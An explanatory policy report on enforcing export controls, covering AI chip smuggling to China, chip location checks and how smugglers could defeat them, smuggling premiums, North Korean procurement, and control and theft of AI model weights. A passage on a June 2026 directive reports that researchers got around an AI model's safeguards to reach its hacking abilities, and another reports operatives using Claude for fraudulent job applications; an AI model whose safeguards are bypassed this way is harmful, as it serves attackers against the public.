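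The affair also raised doubts about the American government's will to enforce the controls. The government takes a 25% payment on H200 sales to China, so it gains from Nvidia's business there. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees have begun investigating how the administration treated the company.

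### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can be fooled and sellers may not want to look, so some researchers and lawmakers want the chips to help prove their own location. The method depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. Nvidia, BIS or a contractor runs a trusted server in a known place, such as Singapore.
2. The server sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
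4. The server checks the signature and records how long the exchange took.

The time gives an upper limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. If a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur responds to the Singapore server in 6 milliseconds, it is within 900 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in China, because even a reply from the island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds. Light travels more slowly in optical fibre and networks add delays, which can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer.

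The check only needs to show that the chip is outside China, not find its address. That is easy from Singapore and harder from places near the Chinese coast. Taiwan is about 130 kilometres from the mainland at the narrowest point, so a server there would need an answer in less than a millisecond to rule out the mainland, and an ordinary network delay could cause a false alarm.

The Supermicro defendants would have had trouble passing such a check. The replica servers in the warehouse had no working chips to sign a reply, and moving labels onto them would not have transferred the real chips' keys. The buyer kept ordering for two years, so a monthly check would probably have revealed missing machines before most of the orders went out.

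A smuggler could defeat the method by extracting the chips' keys and having a computer in Malaysia respond for chips in Shenzhen. A flaw shared by a generation of chips could also expose all their keys at once. More simply, a smuggler could keep the chips offline. The seller would then know that they had stopped responding, but not where they were. Some honest data centres also keep their machines disconnected for security, so BIS would have to decide how long a chip may go without responding before treating it as missing.

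Location checks would also do nothing about rented computing power or chips already in China. They would help with newly smuggled chips, because the seller could match a missing chip to an order, identify the buyer, and refuse that buyer's next order.

Goods bound for the DPRK have never had a location check as reliable as timing a chip's signed reply. Steel, pumps and bearings cannot transmit their location. The closest parallel is the identification system that ships must use to broadcast their name and position. The UN Panel found that tankers supplying the DPRK transmitted false identities, and the De Yi switched its system off soon after leaving port. A ship can broadcast a false position, but the time a chip takes to return a signed reply limits how far away it can be, whatever location is claimed. Ships that stopped broadcasting could still deliver their cargo if no government stopped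 them. Similarly, location checks will not stop chip smuggling if sellers keep supplying customers whose chips stop replying.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such checks and make chipmakers report credible information about diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Alvarez & Marsal. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

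Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had agreed in technical discussions that they could track chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. The industry may also worry that location checks could drive away lawful Chinese customers. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over possible tracking functions in the H20. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that China objected in July 2026 to plans to put this bill and other chip measures into the annual defence bill.

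*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of passing, but on 4 December the final text was not yet public and none of them was law.

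The committee's version of the bill leaves the most important choice, the method of verification, to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that timed signals are only one option. Commerce could instead require "periodic" audits at the buyer's site, which need not be unannounced, or, as Alvarez & Marsal notes, regular statements from licence holders. It would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose a requirement. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or come at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections do, because buyers could otherwise move the evidence before the auditors arrive. If Commerce chose to rely on these statements, the controls would still depend on the kind of paperwork that was falsified to get servers out of the United States.

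## The economics of smuggling

A control that stops few shipments can still raise the cost of all of them. Brokers pay for false paperwork and extra freight, risk losing the goods, and pass these costs on to the buyer. The smuggling premium is the extra price a buyer pays for a good because it is illegal or risky to obtain. The DPRK and China's AI companies both pay such premiums, but they buy in very different quantities, so a percentage that one can easily afford can be crippling for the other.

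### The broker's break-even price

Suppose a broker buys goods for V and sells them to the banned customer for (1 + m)V, where m is the premium. With probability p the broker loses the shipment, to customs or a dishonest partner, and earns nothing from it. Ignoring penalties and other costs, the broker breaks even when expected sales equal the purchase price:

(1 − p) × (1 + m)V = V

Solving for the premium gives:

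m = p ÷ (1 − p)

A broker who loses one shipment in five needs a premium of 25% to break even, and one who loses half needs 100%. Given a premium m, the highest loss rate the broker can bear is m ÷ (1 + m).

Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations includes the purchase and resale prices for two large deals. A broker listed as Mike reportedly bought 4,800 chips for $180 million and resold them for $230 million, a premium of 28%. At those prices, he could have lost up to about 22% of his shipments without losing money. Leslie Zhou reportedly bought about 2,000 chips for roughly $50 million and resold them for $103 million, a premium of 106%, which would cover losses of up to about 51%.

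These percentages are upper limits under the stated assumptions, not estimates of how much was seized. If Mike spent $10 million on freight and paperwork and kept $20 million as profit, the most he could have lost falls from 22% to just under 9%. The limits also assume that the broker, not the buyer, bears the loss.

Actual seizures are probably far below these ceilings. The servers that Malaysia intercepted were worth about 0.1% of the trade that SemiAnalysis found in the 2026 statistics, and a loss rate that low would justify a premium of only about 0.1%. Epoch's 25% detection rate does not belong in the formula, because investigators usually discover a shipment after the buyer has it, when the broker can still go to prison but has already made the sale.

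Another possible explanation for the premium is that brokers charged what Chinese buyers would pay, and earned more or less depending on how cheaply they had bought. Mike's chips sold for about $48,000 each and Zhou's for about $52,000. A third broker, who calls himself William, charged $120 million for 2,400 chips, or $50,000 each. These prices are close together, although Mike seems to have paid about $37,500 a chip and Zhou only about $25,000. Zhou's cost is a rough figure, and if he had paid as much per chip as Mike, his ceiling would fall from 51% to 27%.

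### Fines and prison

A penalty adds a cost that the broker has to recover from successful sales. If the broker has a probability q of paying a penalty worth F to him, the break-even premium becomes:

m = (p + q × F ÷ V) ÷ (1 − p)

Under US rules, the civil fine can reach twice the value of the deal. If every lost shipment also brought a fine of that size, the share of shipments Mike could lose and still break even would fall from 22% to 8.5%, and Zhou's would fall from 51% to 26%. The fine doesn't change the calculation for a broker in Shenzhen who never pays it.

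The threat of prison raises the break-even premium more on small deals than on large ones. Suppose a broker faces a 10% chance of a sentence he would pay $20 million to avoid. That risk is equivalent to a $2 million cost, which adds about one percentage point to the premium on a $180 million deal. On a $1 million deal it adds 200 points, so he would have to triple the price. Prosecutors can offset some of this by concentrating on the largest cases, as they have with Supermicro, but the threat of prison still gives smugglers a reason to deal in bulk.

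Bulk dealing also has lower running costs. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, modelled two ways of smuggling. If many shell companies placed small orders, the Chinese buyer would get about 20% less computing power per dollar, equivalent to a 25% premium. If a few cloud companies ordered in bulk and sent on most of the chips, the buyer would get only 3% less, equivalent to a 3% premium. These estimates are very uncertain, with a range of 0.4% to 96% for the shell companies, and the model assumed that smugglers charge only enough to break even.

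Grunewald and Aird also forecast that a determined effort would bring roughly 5,500 advanced chips into China in 2025, with an upper limit of 200,000. Epoch's median estimate for that year is 280,000. The cost model behind the forecast may explain part of the gap between the two figures, because the route Grunewald and Aird thought cheapest looks much like the one prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, and it proved able to carry far more chips than they expected.

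### Street prices in 2025 and 2026

The price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips nearly doubled in China between late 2025 and April 2026, according to Reuters reporters Pan, Mo and Chen (2026). *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* cites four industry sources for the Chinese prices and two for the American ones. Later figures come from Tom's Hardware, which relayed a Financial Times survey of chip traders in June, and from Ferreira in November.

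| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Premium | Highest loss rate it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $590,000) | About $500,000 | 17% | 15% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | About $550,000 | 86% | 46% |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) | About $550,000 in April | About 100% | About 50% |
| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | A fifth to a sixth of that | 400% to 500% | 80% to 83% |

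The June premium is even higher if calculated from Tom's Hardware's own American price for the same type of server, which is nearly $400,000. The November figure is the highest asking price, so many buyers probably paid less.

Scarcity explains the rising premium better than risk does, because anyone who still has servers can charge far more than the risk would justify. If risk alone explained it, smugglers would have gone from losing at most 15% of their shipments to losing four-fifths of them in a year, which is hard to believe. The sources for the April report gave several causes, including the March prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder and strong demand from Chinese technology companies. Chinese AI models' share of worldwide use had risen from 5% to 32% in a year, according to Morgan Stanley. Taiwan and Malaysia also opened smuggling investigations, which disrupted the traders' usual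 routes.

Beijing added to the shortage when its customs officers held H200 chips at the border, although the United States had approved their sale. Some Chinese companies then considered buying the chips from smugglers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*.

The price of A100 servers tripled to as much as 600,000 yuan, rising even faster than the price of B300 servers. Per unit of computing power, A100 servers cost a little over half as much as B300 servers in late 2025, but about 85% as much in June. Buyers were evidently short of computing power of any kind.

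A rise in price is poor evidence of how well enforcement works, because stronger demand also raises the price. Tighter enforcement reduces the number of chips that get through, while stronger demand increases it. SemiAnalysis estimates that at least $11 billion of servers were visible in the 2026 trade statistics. A great deal of hardware still got through, so demand probably explains much of the price increase.

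Low prices are also ambiguous. In 2024, using banned Nvidia chips cost less in China than in the United States, according to a Financial Times report cited in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. Smuggled chips were plentiful then, and the controls added little to the cost of computing. By June 2026, rental prices in China matched or exceeded American ones.

The November 2026 rule on rented computing power may have widened smugglers' margins, because chips became easier to find outside China while sellers inside it were asking record prices. Stan reports that many of the B300s on offer after the rule had been meant for data centres serving Chinese companies, and that data centres in Asia were looking for American tenants as rental prices dipped. Nvidia reportedly stopped sending servers to four Southeast Asian countries, which should cut smugglers' supply of new machines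 but not of those already delivered.

### Park and Walsh's study of North Korean buyers

Higher premiums can also change who does the smuggling. John Park and Jim Walsh studied this in *Stopping North Korea, Inc.* (2016). Over three years, they interviewed defectors who had worked for North Korea's state trading companies, which buy both lawful and banned goods for the regime. They examined how these companies found partners, financed deals, wrote contracts and moved goods.

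Park explained the study's main finding in a Brookings discussion (*Stopping North Korea, Inc*, 2016, transcript). When sanctions made deals riskier, private Chinese companies asked North Korean customers for higher commissions rather than refusing them, and the higher pay attracted more capable companies. These middlemen hired others to handle transport and finance. The North Korean client paid most of the money on delivery, so banks saw little movement of funds early in a deal. Payment on delivery also leaves the middleman carrying the risk, as the break-even formula assumes.

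The Belfer Center's research summary *Stopping North Korea, Inc* concludes that sanctions failed to keep weapons goods from the DPRK and in some ways improved its ability to buy them. Park called this a "sanction paradox" in a Hong Kong lecture, described in Asia Society's *The Sanctions Paradox* (2016). In an earlier interview, published as Daily NK's *Black Coal, Black Boxes and Sanctions*, he compared overusing sanctions to overprescribing antibiotics. By that analogy, sanctions remove weak traders and leave resistant ones in business.

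Park and Walsh thought that some parts of the weapons programmes would continue to need foreign goods, and they still supported better-designed efforts to keep those goods from North Korea. They also found that large Chinese financial companies that wanted to do business in New York or Geneva had begun hiring compliance staff to keep North Korean customers away. Sanctions therefore drove some capable firms out of the trade while drawing others in.

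### Sanctions or China's market?

The study's own evidence supports a different explanation for the better middlemen. In October 2009, Premier Wen Jiabao led a large delegation to Pyongyang and signed economic agreements that, in Park's view, signaled to Chinese companies that trading with North Korea was acceptable. Trade then rose steeply. North Korea was exporting coal at near-peak prices, and much of the money stayed in China, where it could pay for procurement. North Korean managers moved to Chinese cities with their families and learned how the market worked. China's industry was also growing quickly, so there were more goods to buy and more experienced traders to buy them through.

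Nearly all of this could have happened without sanctions. The UN tightened its measures in June 2009, four months before Wen's visit, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Better evidence would show whether commissions jumped after each new resolution and whether the trading companies became better at buying banned goods than ordinary ones, but the study doesn't track either over time.

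Jonathan Pollack, a Korea specialist at Brookings (not the analyst who studied North Korea's lathes), raised several problems with the study at the discussion. The sample was small, the interviews dated from 2014, and the trade data in one chart stopped in 2011. He also asked whether there was a limit to the commissions North Korea could pay. Walsh accepted most of this and called the study a snapshot.

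Park said that detailed questions about costs, revenue and contracts quickly showed whether a defector had really done business. Such questions are a good test of experience, but they do not show whether the person was right about why commissions rose. A manager who paid a higher fee may have blamed sanctions when the middleman was charging more because the market was booming. Managers are also more likely to remember deals that went through than purchases their superiors abandoned as too expensive, which would make sanctions look less effective than they were.

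The interviews are good evidence that middlemen charged for risk and that the trade became more professional, but much weaker evidence that sanctions left the DPRK better at procurement overall. Without sanctions, it could have ordered directly from European or Japanese manufacturers. The interviews also predate the sanctions of 2016 and 2017, which targeted the country's income as well as its purchases.

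### When enforcement selects better smugglers

The break-even formula can show how a crackdown might help skilled smugglers. Suppose careless brokers lose 20% of their shipments and skilled ones lose 5%, and a crackdown doubles both rates.

| | Careless broker | Skilled broker |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rate before the crackdown | 20% | 5% |
| Break-even premium before | 25% | 5% |
| Loss rate after | 40% | 10% |
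| Break-even premium after | 67% | 11% |

If buyers need the careless brokers to meet their demand, the premium has to be high enough to keep those brokers in business. A skilled broker selling at the same price makes about 19 cents on each dollar before the crackdown and 50 cents after it, despite losing twice as many shipments. The extra profit gives other skilled traders a reason to enter. If enough of them did, they could supply the whole market at a premium of 11%, less than half the premium buyers paid before the crackdown.

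The outcome depends on the premium buyers will pay. If nobody will pay a premium above 40%, careless brokers go out of business and the skilled ones remain, with fewer goods to sell. If nobody will pay more than 10%, the trade stops. Pollack's question about the limit on commissions therefore matters as much as the interviews.

The effect of enforcement also depends on whom it reaches. Routine customs checks mostly catch false labels and clumsy paperwork, so they hurt careless smugglers. Skilled middlemen have more to fear from measures aimed at their other business, such as cutting off their access to American banks. Chinese authorities went further in 2016, when they detained the chief executive of Dandong Hongxiang, the company that handled half a billion dollars of trade with North Korea. Walsh also proposed paying traders to inform on competitors, because traders know much better than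 customs officers which middlemen are skilled. Mallory and colleagues found that authorities had sanctioned fewer than a third of the best targets in procurement and transport, so much of this kind of enforcement remains untried.

The blog post *John S. Park of the Harvard Kennedy School thinks North Korea has* (2014) called for more effort in reply to an early version of Park's argument. It argued that Al Qaeda, Iran and the Medellín cartel all had clever money launderers, yet the US Treasury hurt them by assigning enough investigators. The comparison has some force, although none of the three had a large neighbour willing to keep it supplied.

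AI chip smuggling has also become more professional. Epoch's list includes a college student who carried six A100 chips, while the Supermicro defendants allegedly moved servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This difference could be a selection effect, but Chinese demand also grew enormously between the two cases, just as China's market grew while the DPRK was finding better middlemen. Prices and quantities in 2027 may give a clearer answer by showing whether new brokers have replaced the defendants prosecuted in 2026.

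### What a premium costs the DPRK

The DPRK can pay a premium only in foreign currency, which it earns by selling coal and arms, sending workers abroad and stealing cryptocurrency. Stangarone (2021), in *Removing Sanctions on North Korea*, judged that sanctions had cut the country's lawful income but looked less effective by other measures.

Overseas labour brought the North Korean government an estimated $450 million to $800 million in 2025 and is one of its better-documented sources of revenue. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 of the workers are in China and 15,000 to 30,000 are in Russia, where a labourer earns about $7,500 a year on average. The government confiscates 80% to 90% of wages, and some workers end up owing it money.

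These figures are roughly consistent. If there were 101,280 workers, the top of the team's range, and each earned the Russian average and the government took 90%, it would collect about $680 million. Wages in China are often much lower, so reaching $800 million would require a group of much better-paid workers. North Korean IT workers, some of whom earn up to $10,000 a month, could make up the difference.

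For small, critical items, a premium costs very little. The missile from Kharkiv contained about 290 foreign electronic parts. If they normally cost $20 each and the DPRK paid ten times that, it would have paid $58,000, about what the state takes from nine labourers in Russia in a year. The 3,000 tonnes of submarine steel that O Yong Ho sought in Moscow were worth a little over $10 million. A 100% premium would have cost another $10 million, or what the state takes from about 1,600 labourers in a year. That is a noticeable sum, but only 1% to 2% of what overseas labour brings in.

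Premiums are a bigger burden on bulk goods. The DPRK allegedly imported three million barrels of refined oil above its cap in 2025, which would cost nearly $400 million at about a dollar a kilogram. A 25% premium would add nearly $100 million, between an eighth and a fifth of the DPRK's earnings from overseas labour. Russia may charge a smaller premium, or none, because it wants North Korean arms.

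Workers bear much of this cost, since the government can meet higher prices by taking a larger share of their wages. A country's average income is therefore a poor guide to how much its government can spend on weapons. Sanctions that reduce the government's foreign earnings make every smuggling premium harder to pay, whereas a ban on one part may add only a few thousand dollars to the cost of a missile.

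### What a premium costs Chinese AI companies

Chinese AI companies have far more money, but they need expensive goods in large numbers. The servers for a cluster of 100,000 B300 chips would cost about $6.9 billion at the American price, $12.8 billion at the Chinese price of April 2026, and more than $42 billion at the highest price asked in November.

A data centre also needs buildings, power, cooling and networking, so a premium on servers raises its total cost by a smaller percentage. If servers make up a share s of the total cost, a premium of m raises that total by s × m. If the share is 60%, the late-2025 premium of 17% adds about 10% to the total, and a company with a fixed budget can still build about nine-tenths of what it wanted. At April's premium of 86% it can build two-thirds, and at 400% less than a third.

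Buyers will pay such premiums if the computing power earns enough. In April, renting a B300 server cost as much as 190,000 yuan a month. At that rate, a server bought for 7 million yuan would earn back its price in a little over three years, before electricity and other costs. That is a long time for hardware when Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two, which suggests that buyers expected rents to stay high or wanted computing power for reasons other than rental income. Many large companies fear American sanctions if they own the servers, so they rent from smaller firms that carry the legal risk.

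Buyers' alternatives limit the premium on smuggled chips. Licensed H200s carry a 25% payment to the US government. Even if Nvidia passed all of it on to buyers, the markup would be far below the premium on smuggled B300s since April, although a B300 has about three and a half times the computing power of an H200. If Beijing let H200s in freely, smugglers would probably have to cut their prices, but China would also gain a great deal of legal computing power.

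Huawei is the other main alternative. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reports that large technology companies rushed to order its chips after a new AI model suggested that they could perform very well. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that China's plentiful green energy would let companies use more chips to make up for their lower efficiency. Electricity is a small part of the cost. A B300 server that draws 15 kilowatts, including cooling, would use about $13,000 of power a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Even a machine that needed four times as much power would add little to the bill compared with a premium of several hundred thousand dollars. But Huawei could not make enough of its newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, to meet demand in mid-2026, and its software was well behind Nvidia's.

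### When higher prices are enough

Controls that only raise prices still limit a buyer who has a limited budget and needs the good in bulk. Frontier AI developers spend most of their money on computing power, and the Chinese ones compete with American companies that pay no premium. A Chinese company that pays twice as much for its servers has to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers. If investors or the state cover the extra cost, the premium takes money from other uses, and the controls have a smaller effect on AI.

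Price matters much less to a buyer who needs only a small amount of computing power. Twenty-seven B300 servers would meet BIS's threshold for rented computing power, which is equivalent to about 760 H100s. They would cost about $15 million in the United States and $92 million at the highest price asked in Shenzhen in November. A Chinese weapons laboratory could easily pay the Shenzhen price. Even the DPRK could cover it with between a ninth and a fifth of what its overseas workers earned for the government in 2025.

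## Model weights and other goods that travel as data

The AI servers that the DPRK could afford would be useless without a model to run. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Because the weights are a computer file, a thief can copy them without shipping anything through customs, and the owner still has the original.

### A file instead of a shipment

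Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer them in under two hours. Training the model took about 2,000 servers, but a single B300 server has enough memory to run it for a small number of users. Someone who stole the weights could therefore run the model with a tiny fraction of the chips used to train it, but would still need many more to serve millions of customers.

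Meta published that model, so nobody had to steal it. The leading American developers have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access to models on their own servers, as Vagle explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026). Someone who stole such a file could make a thousand copies at almost no cost, whereas a smuggler who diverts one server can sell it only once.

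### The chance of a breach

The quantity leaked is a poor measure of the damage from stolen model weights, because the first copy does nearly all of it. Suppose attackers make ten independent attempts on a laboratory, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If better defences halve the chance per attempt to 10%, the chance of at least one success falls only to 65%. By contrast, if customs officers halved the share of smuggled servers getting through, half as many would arrive.

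Time matters too, because a stolen model loses value as better ones appear. If thefts succeed at an average rate of r a year, and each stolen model stays useful for T years, the share of the time in which the thief holds a useful model is roughly:

share of time = 1 − e^(−r × T)

If a thief steals a model once every four years on average and each stolen model stays useful for three months, the thief has a useful model about 6% of the time. If each stays useful for two years, that rises to 39%. Halving the useful life reduces this share as much as halving the rate of theft, so a developer that improves its models quickly gets some protection even if its security stays the same.

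How long a stolen model stays useful depends on the thief's purpose. A company that wants to compete with the best chatbots needs the newest model, and a stolen one is worth little to it once a free model matches it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best openly published models trailed the best private ones by about three months on average. A hacking unit or weapons laboratory cares more about whether the model can do a particular task, and a model that could do it in 2026 will still be able to in 2030.

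### The January 2025 rule

The United States first tried to control model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes a new control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, roughly two and a half times what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open ones, even if their training exceeded the threshold.

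The AI Diffusion Rule barred exporters from sending controlled weights to China, Russia or other countries under American arms embargoes. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could store the weights, and only in highly secure data centres, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced with American chips.

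Customs officers cannot inspect a file in transit, so BIS set security requirements for the places that would hold it. The rule, archived in AGORA as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required dedicated storage devices, windowless server rooms, and either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Data centres also had to limit how fast information could leave. If the weights could be copied out through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For an 810-gigabyte model, this would apply to any connection faster than about 50 kilobytes a second.

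Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and until January 2026 for the storage conditions. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which remained in the regulations for another 18 months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's watchdog agency, found that the rule was still legally in effect although nobody was applying it, and that the department should have submitted the announcement to Congress. Morrison Foerster notes that a November 2026 rule deleted 4E091, the control list entry for weights. In that rule, BIS named "algorithmic theft" among the threats that advanced AI could support.

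### The directive to Anthropic

The second attempt lasted 18 days. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could receive its Mythos and Fable models. The department acted after a US company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could access their hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

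Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later, after reviewing its national security concerns, it lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

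The letter treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had taken the opposite view of remote software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

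The episode was a crude enforcement success. One letter to one company cut off every foreign user, and smugglers could not have evaded it by relabelling shipments. BIS has never had that much control over chips after they are sold. But the letter worked only because the weights were still on servers that Anthropic controlled, and it would not have stopped anyone from using a stolen copy.

As of December 2026, no entry on the US control list covers model weights. BIS can still use its general powers to block exports to military and intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and it could send another company a letter like Anthropic's. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also create a temporary list entry for models above a stated technical level. Stealing weights remains a crime under trade secret and computer crime laws.

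### Weights that anyone can download

None of this applies to weights that a developer chooses to publish. The 2025 rule exempted intentional publication, and American export law generally doesn't cover published information. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are public, and that export controls can still help only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Many of the strongest open models also come from Chinese companies, which have no reason to follow American policy on publication.

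The United States has tried to control published software before. In 1991, when American law classed strong encryption as a munition, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for three years, dropped the case in 1996 without charges, and relaxed most of its encryption controls by 2000. Any attempt to license the publication of weights would also face a constitutional challenge, because Vagle notes that it is unclear whether weights count as protected speech.

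A North Korean laboratory with a few smuggled servers could already download a capable model for free. That model would trail the frontier by some months, so stealing a frontier model would gain the laboratory only the difference between the two.

### Stolen money

North Korea's best-documented success with digital goods is stealing cryptocurrency. In its final report of March 2024, the UN Panel of Experts said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023. The attacks brought in about $3 billion, an average of about $52 million each. The Panel also cited one member state's estimate that hacking supplied about half of the country's foreign currency.

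The thefts have since become much larger. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to the DPRK within days. On about 29 October 2026 hackers stole from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI put the loss at more than $6 billion and blamed a North Korean campaign it calls TraderTraitor (Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, calls it the largest hack in the history of crypto.

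*North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026), from TRM Labs, another tracing company, counts 100 incidents since 2017. Five of them brought in $9.1 billion, 71% of the total, and Binance alone accounts for half. The average of $52 million in the Panel's cases is therefore a poor guide to the size of the next theft. Stopping the other 95 attacks would have prevented less than a third of the losses.

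Stolen money can sometimes be recovered, unlike a copied file. Companies that issue dollar-linked tokens and the security council of one blockchain froze nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft, about 42% of the total. The roughly $3.7 billion left is more than four times the highest estimate of what overseas workers earned the DPRK government in 2025. Greig reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) that within days the hackers had made thousands of apparently automated transactions to hide the money's origin. Converting it into usable currency takes time and money, but even at November's highest street price, 27 B300 servers would cost only about 2.5% of what remained. Cryptocurrency theft therefore weakens controls that depend on making chips expensive.

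### Stolen designs and borrowed knowledge

North Korean hackers also steal technical information, but its value is harder to measure. Reuters revealed in 2023 that they had broken into the Russian missile maker NPO Mashinostroyeniya, but it could not establish whether they took any data. Markus Schiller, a missile expert, told Reuters that plans alone would not help North Korea much in building such missiles.

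A US indictment of July 2024 accused a North Korean hacker's group of taking more than 30 gigabytes of data from an American defence contractor. Much of it dated from 2010 or earlier, so it may have been less valuable than its volume suggests, which is a reason to be careful with any count of stolen gigabytes. Stolen model weights are easier to use than stolen missile drawings because they are the finished product. An engineer still has to make the part from a drawing, but needs only suitable servers and some skill to run the weights.

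Some knowledge arrived openly, through the North Korean students in China and through joint research with foreign scientists. Joshua Pollack and Scott LaFoy (2018), in *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations*, identified at least 100 papers by North Korean and foreign scientists that had possible military significance. These papers are a minimum measure of what was shared, because conversations in a laboratory or a supervisor's advice leave no published record. But some of the papers may have taught the North Korean scientists nothing they could not have learned from a textbook.

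### IT workers under false names

The DPRK also places people inside foreign companies. Thousands of its IT workers use false or borrowed identities to get remote jobs, and the UN Panel estimated that they earned $250 million to $600 million a year. Most appear to take the jobs for the salary. In June 2025 the US Justice Department described a scheme that used the identities of more than 80 Americans to place workers at over 100 US companies.

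One of those companies was a Californian defence contractor that develops equipment using AI, and prosecutors allege that someone abroad used the scheme to access its export-controlled data. This is the clearest documented case of such a worker at a company that works with AI. The identity-security company Okta reported in 2025 that suspected North Korean applicants had been interviewing at more AI companies since 2023, but interviews don't show that any of them were hired. No published case shows one of these workers with access to a frontier developer's weights.

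Access controls have not stopped North Koreans from using frontier models either. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used Claude to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies, although Anthropic does not offer its services in North Korea.

### How well laboratories guard their weights

The standard measure of laboratory security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which defines five levels by the attackers each should usually stop.

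| Level | Attackers | Resources assumed for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and a few days |
| SL2 | Individual professionals | Up to $10,000 and a few weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About ten people, several months and $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on routine operations | About 100 people, a year and $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | About 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

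North Korea's best hackers probably belong at the fourth level. The money they kept from Binance would cover the budget of a top-level operation more than three times over, but money alone would not provide the thousand specialists it needs. RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic quoted that judgement when it revised its safety policy in February 2026.

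Companies' own commitments have mostly aimed lower. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how quickly data could leave its systems. It said these should stop most attackers, but did not claim that they would stop state programmes that targeted the company specifically. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, published that July, asks developers to plan for at least outside criminals and insiders. Outsiders can do little to check any of these protections.

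Several known leaks come close to a theft of frontier weights:

- **Meta, 2023.** The company gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly.
- **Mistral, 2024.** The French developer confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its models.
- **OpenAI, 2023.** A hacker read employees' internal discussions but did not reach the systems that held the models, according to press reports the following year.
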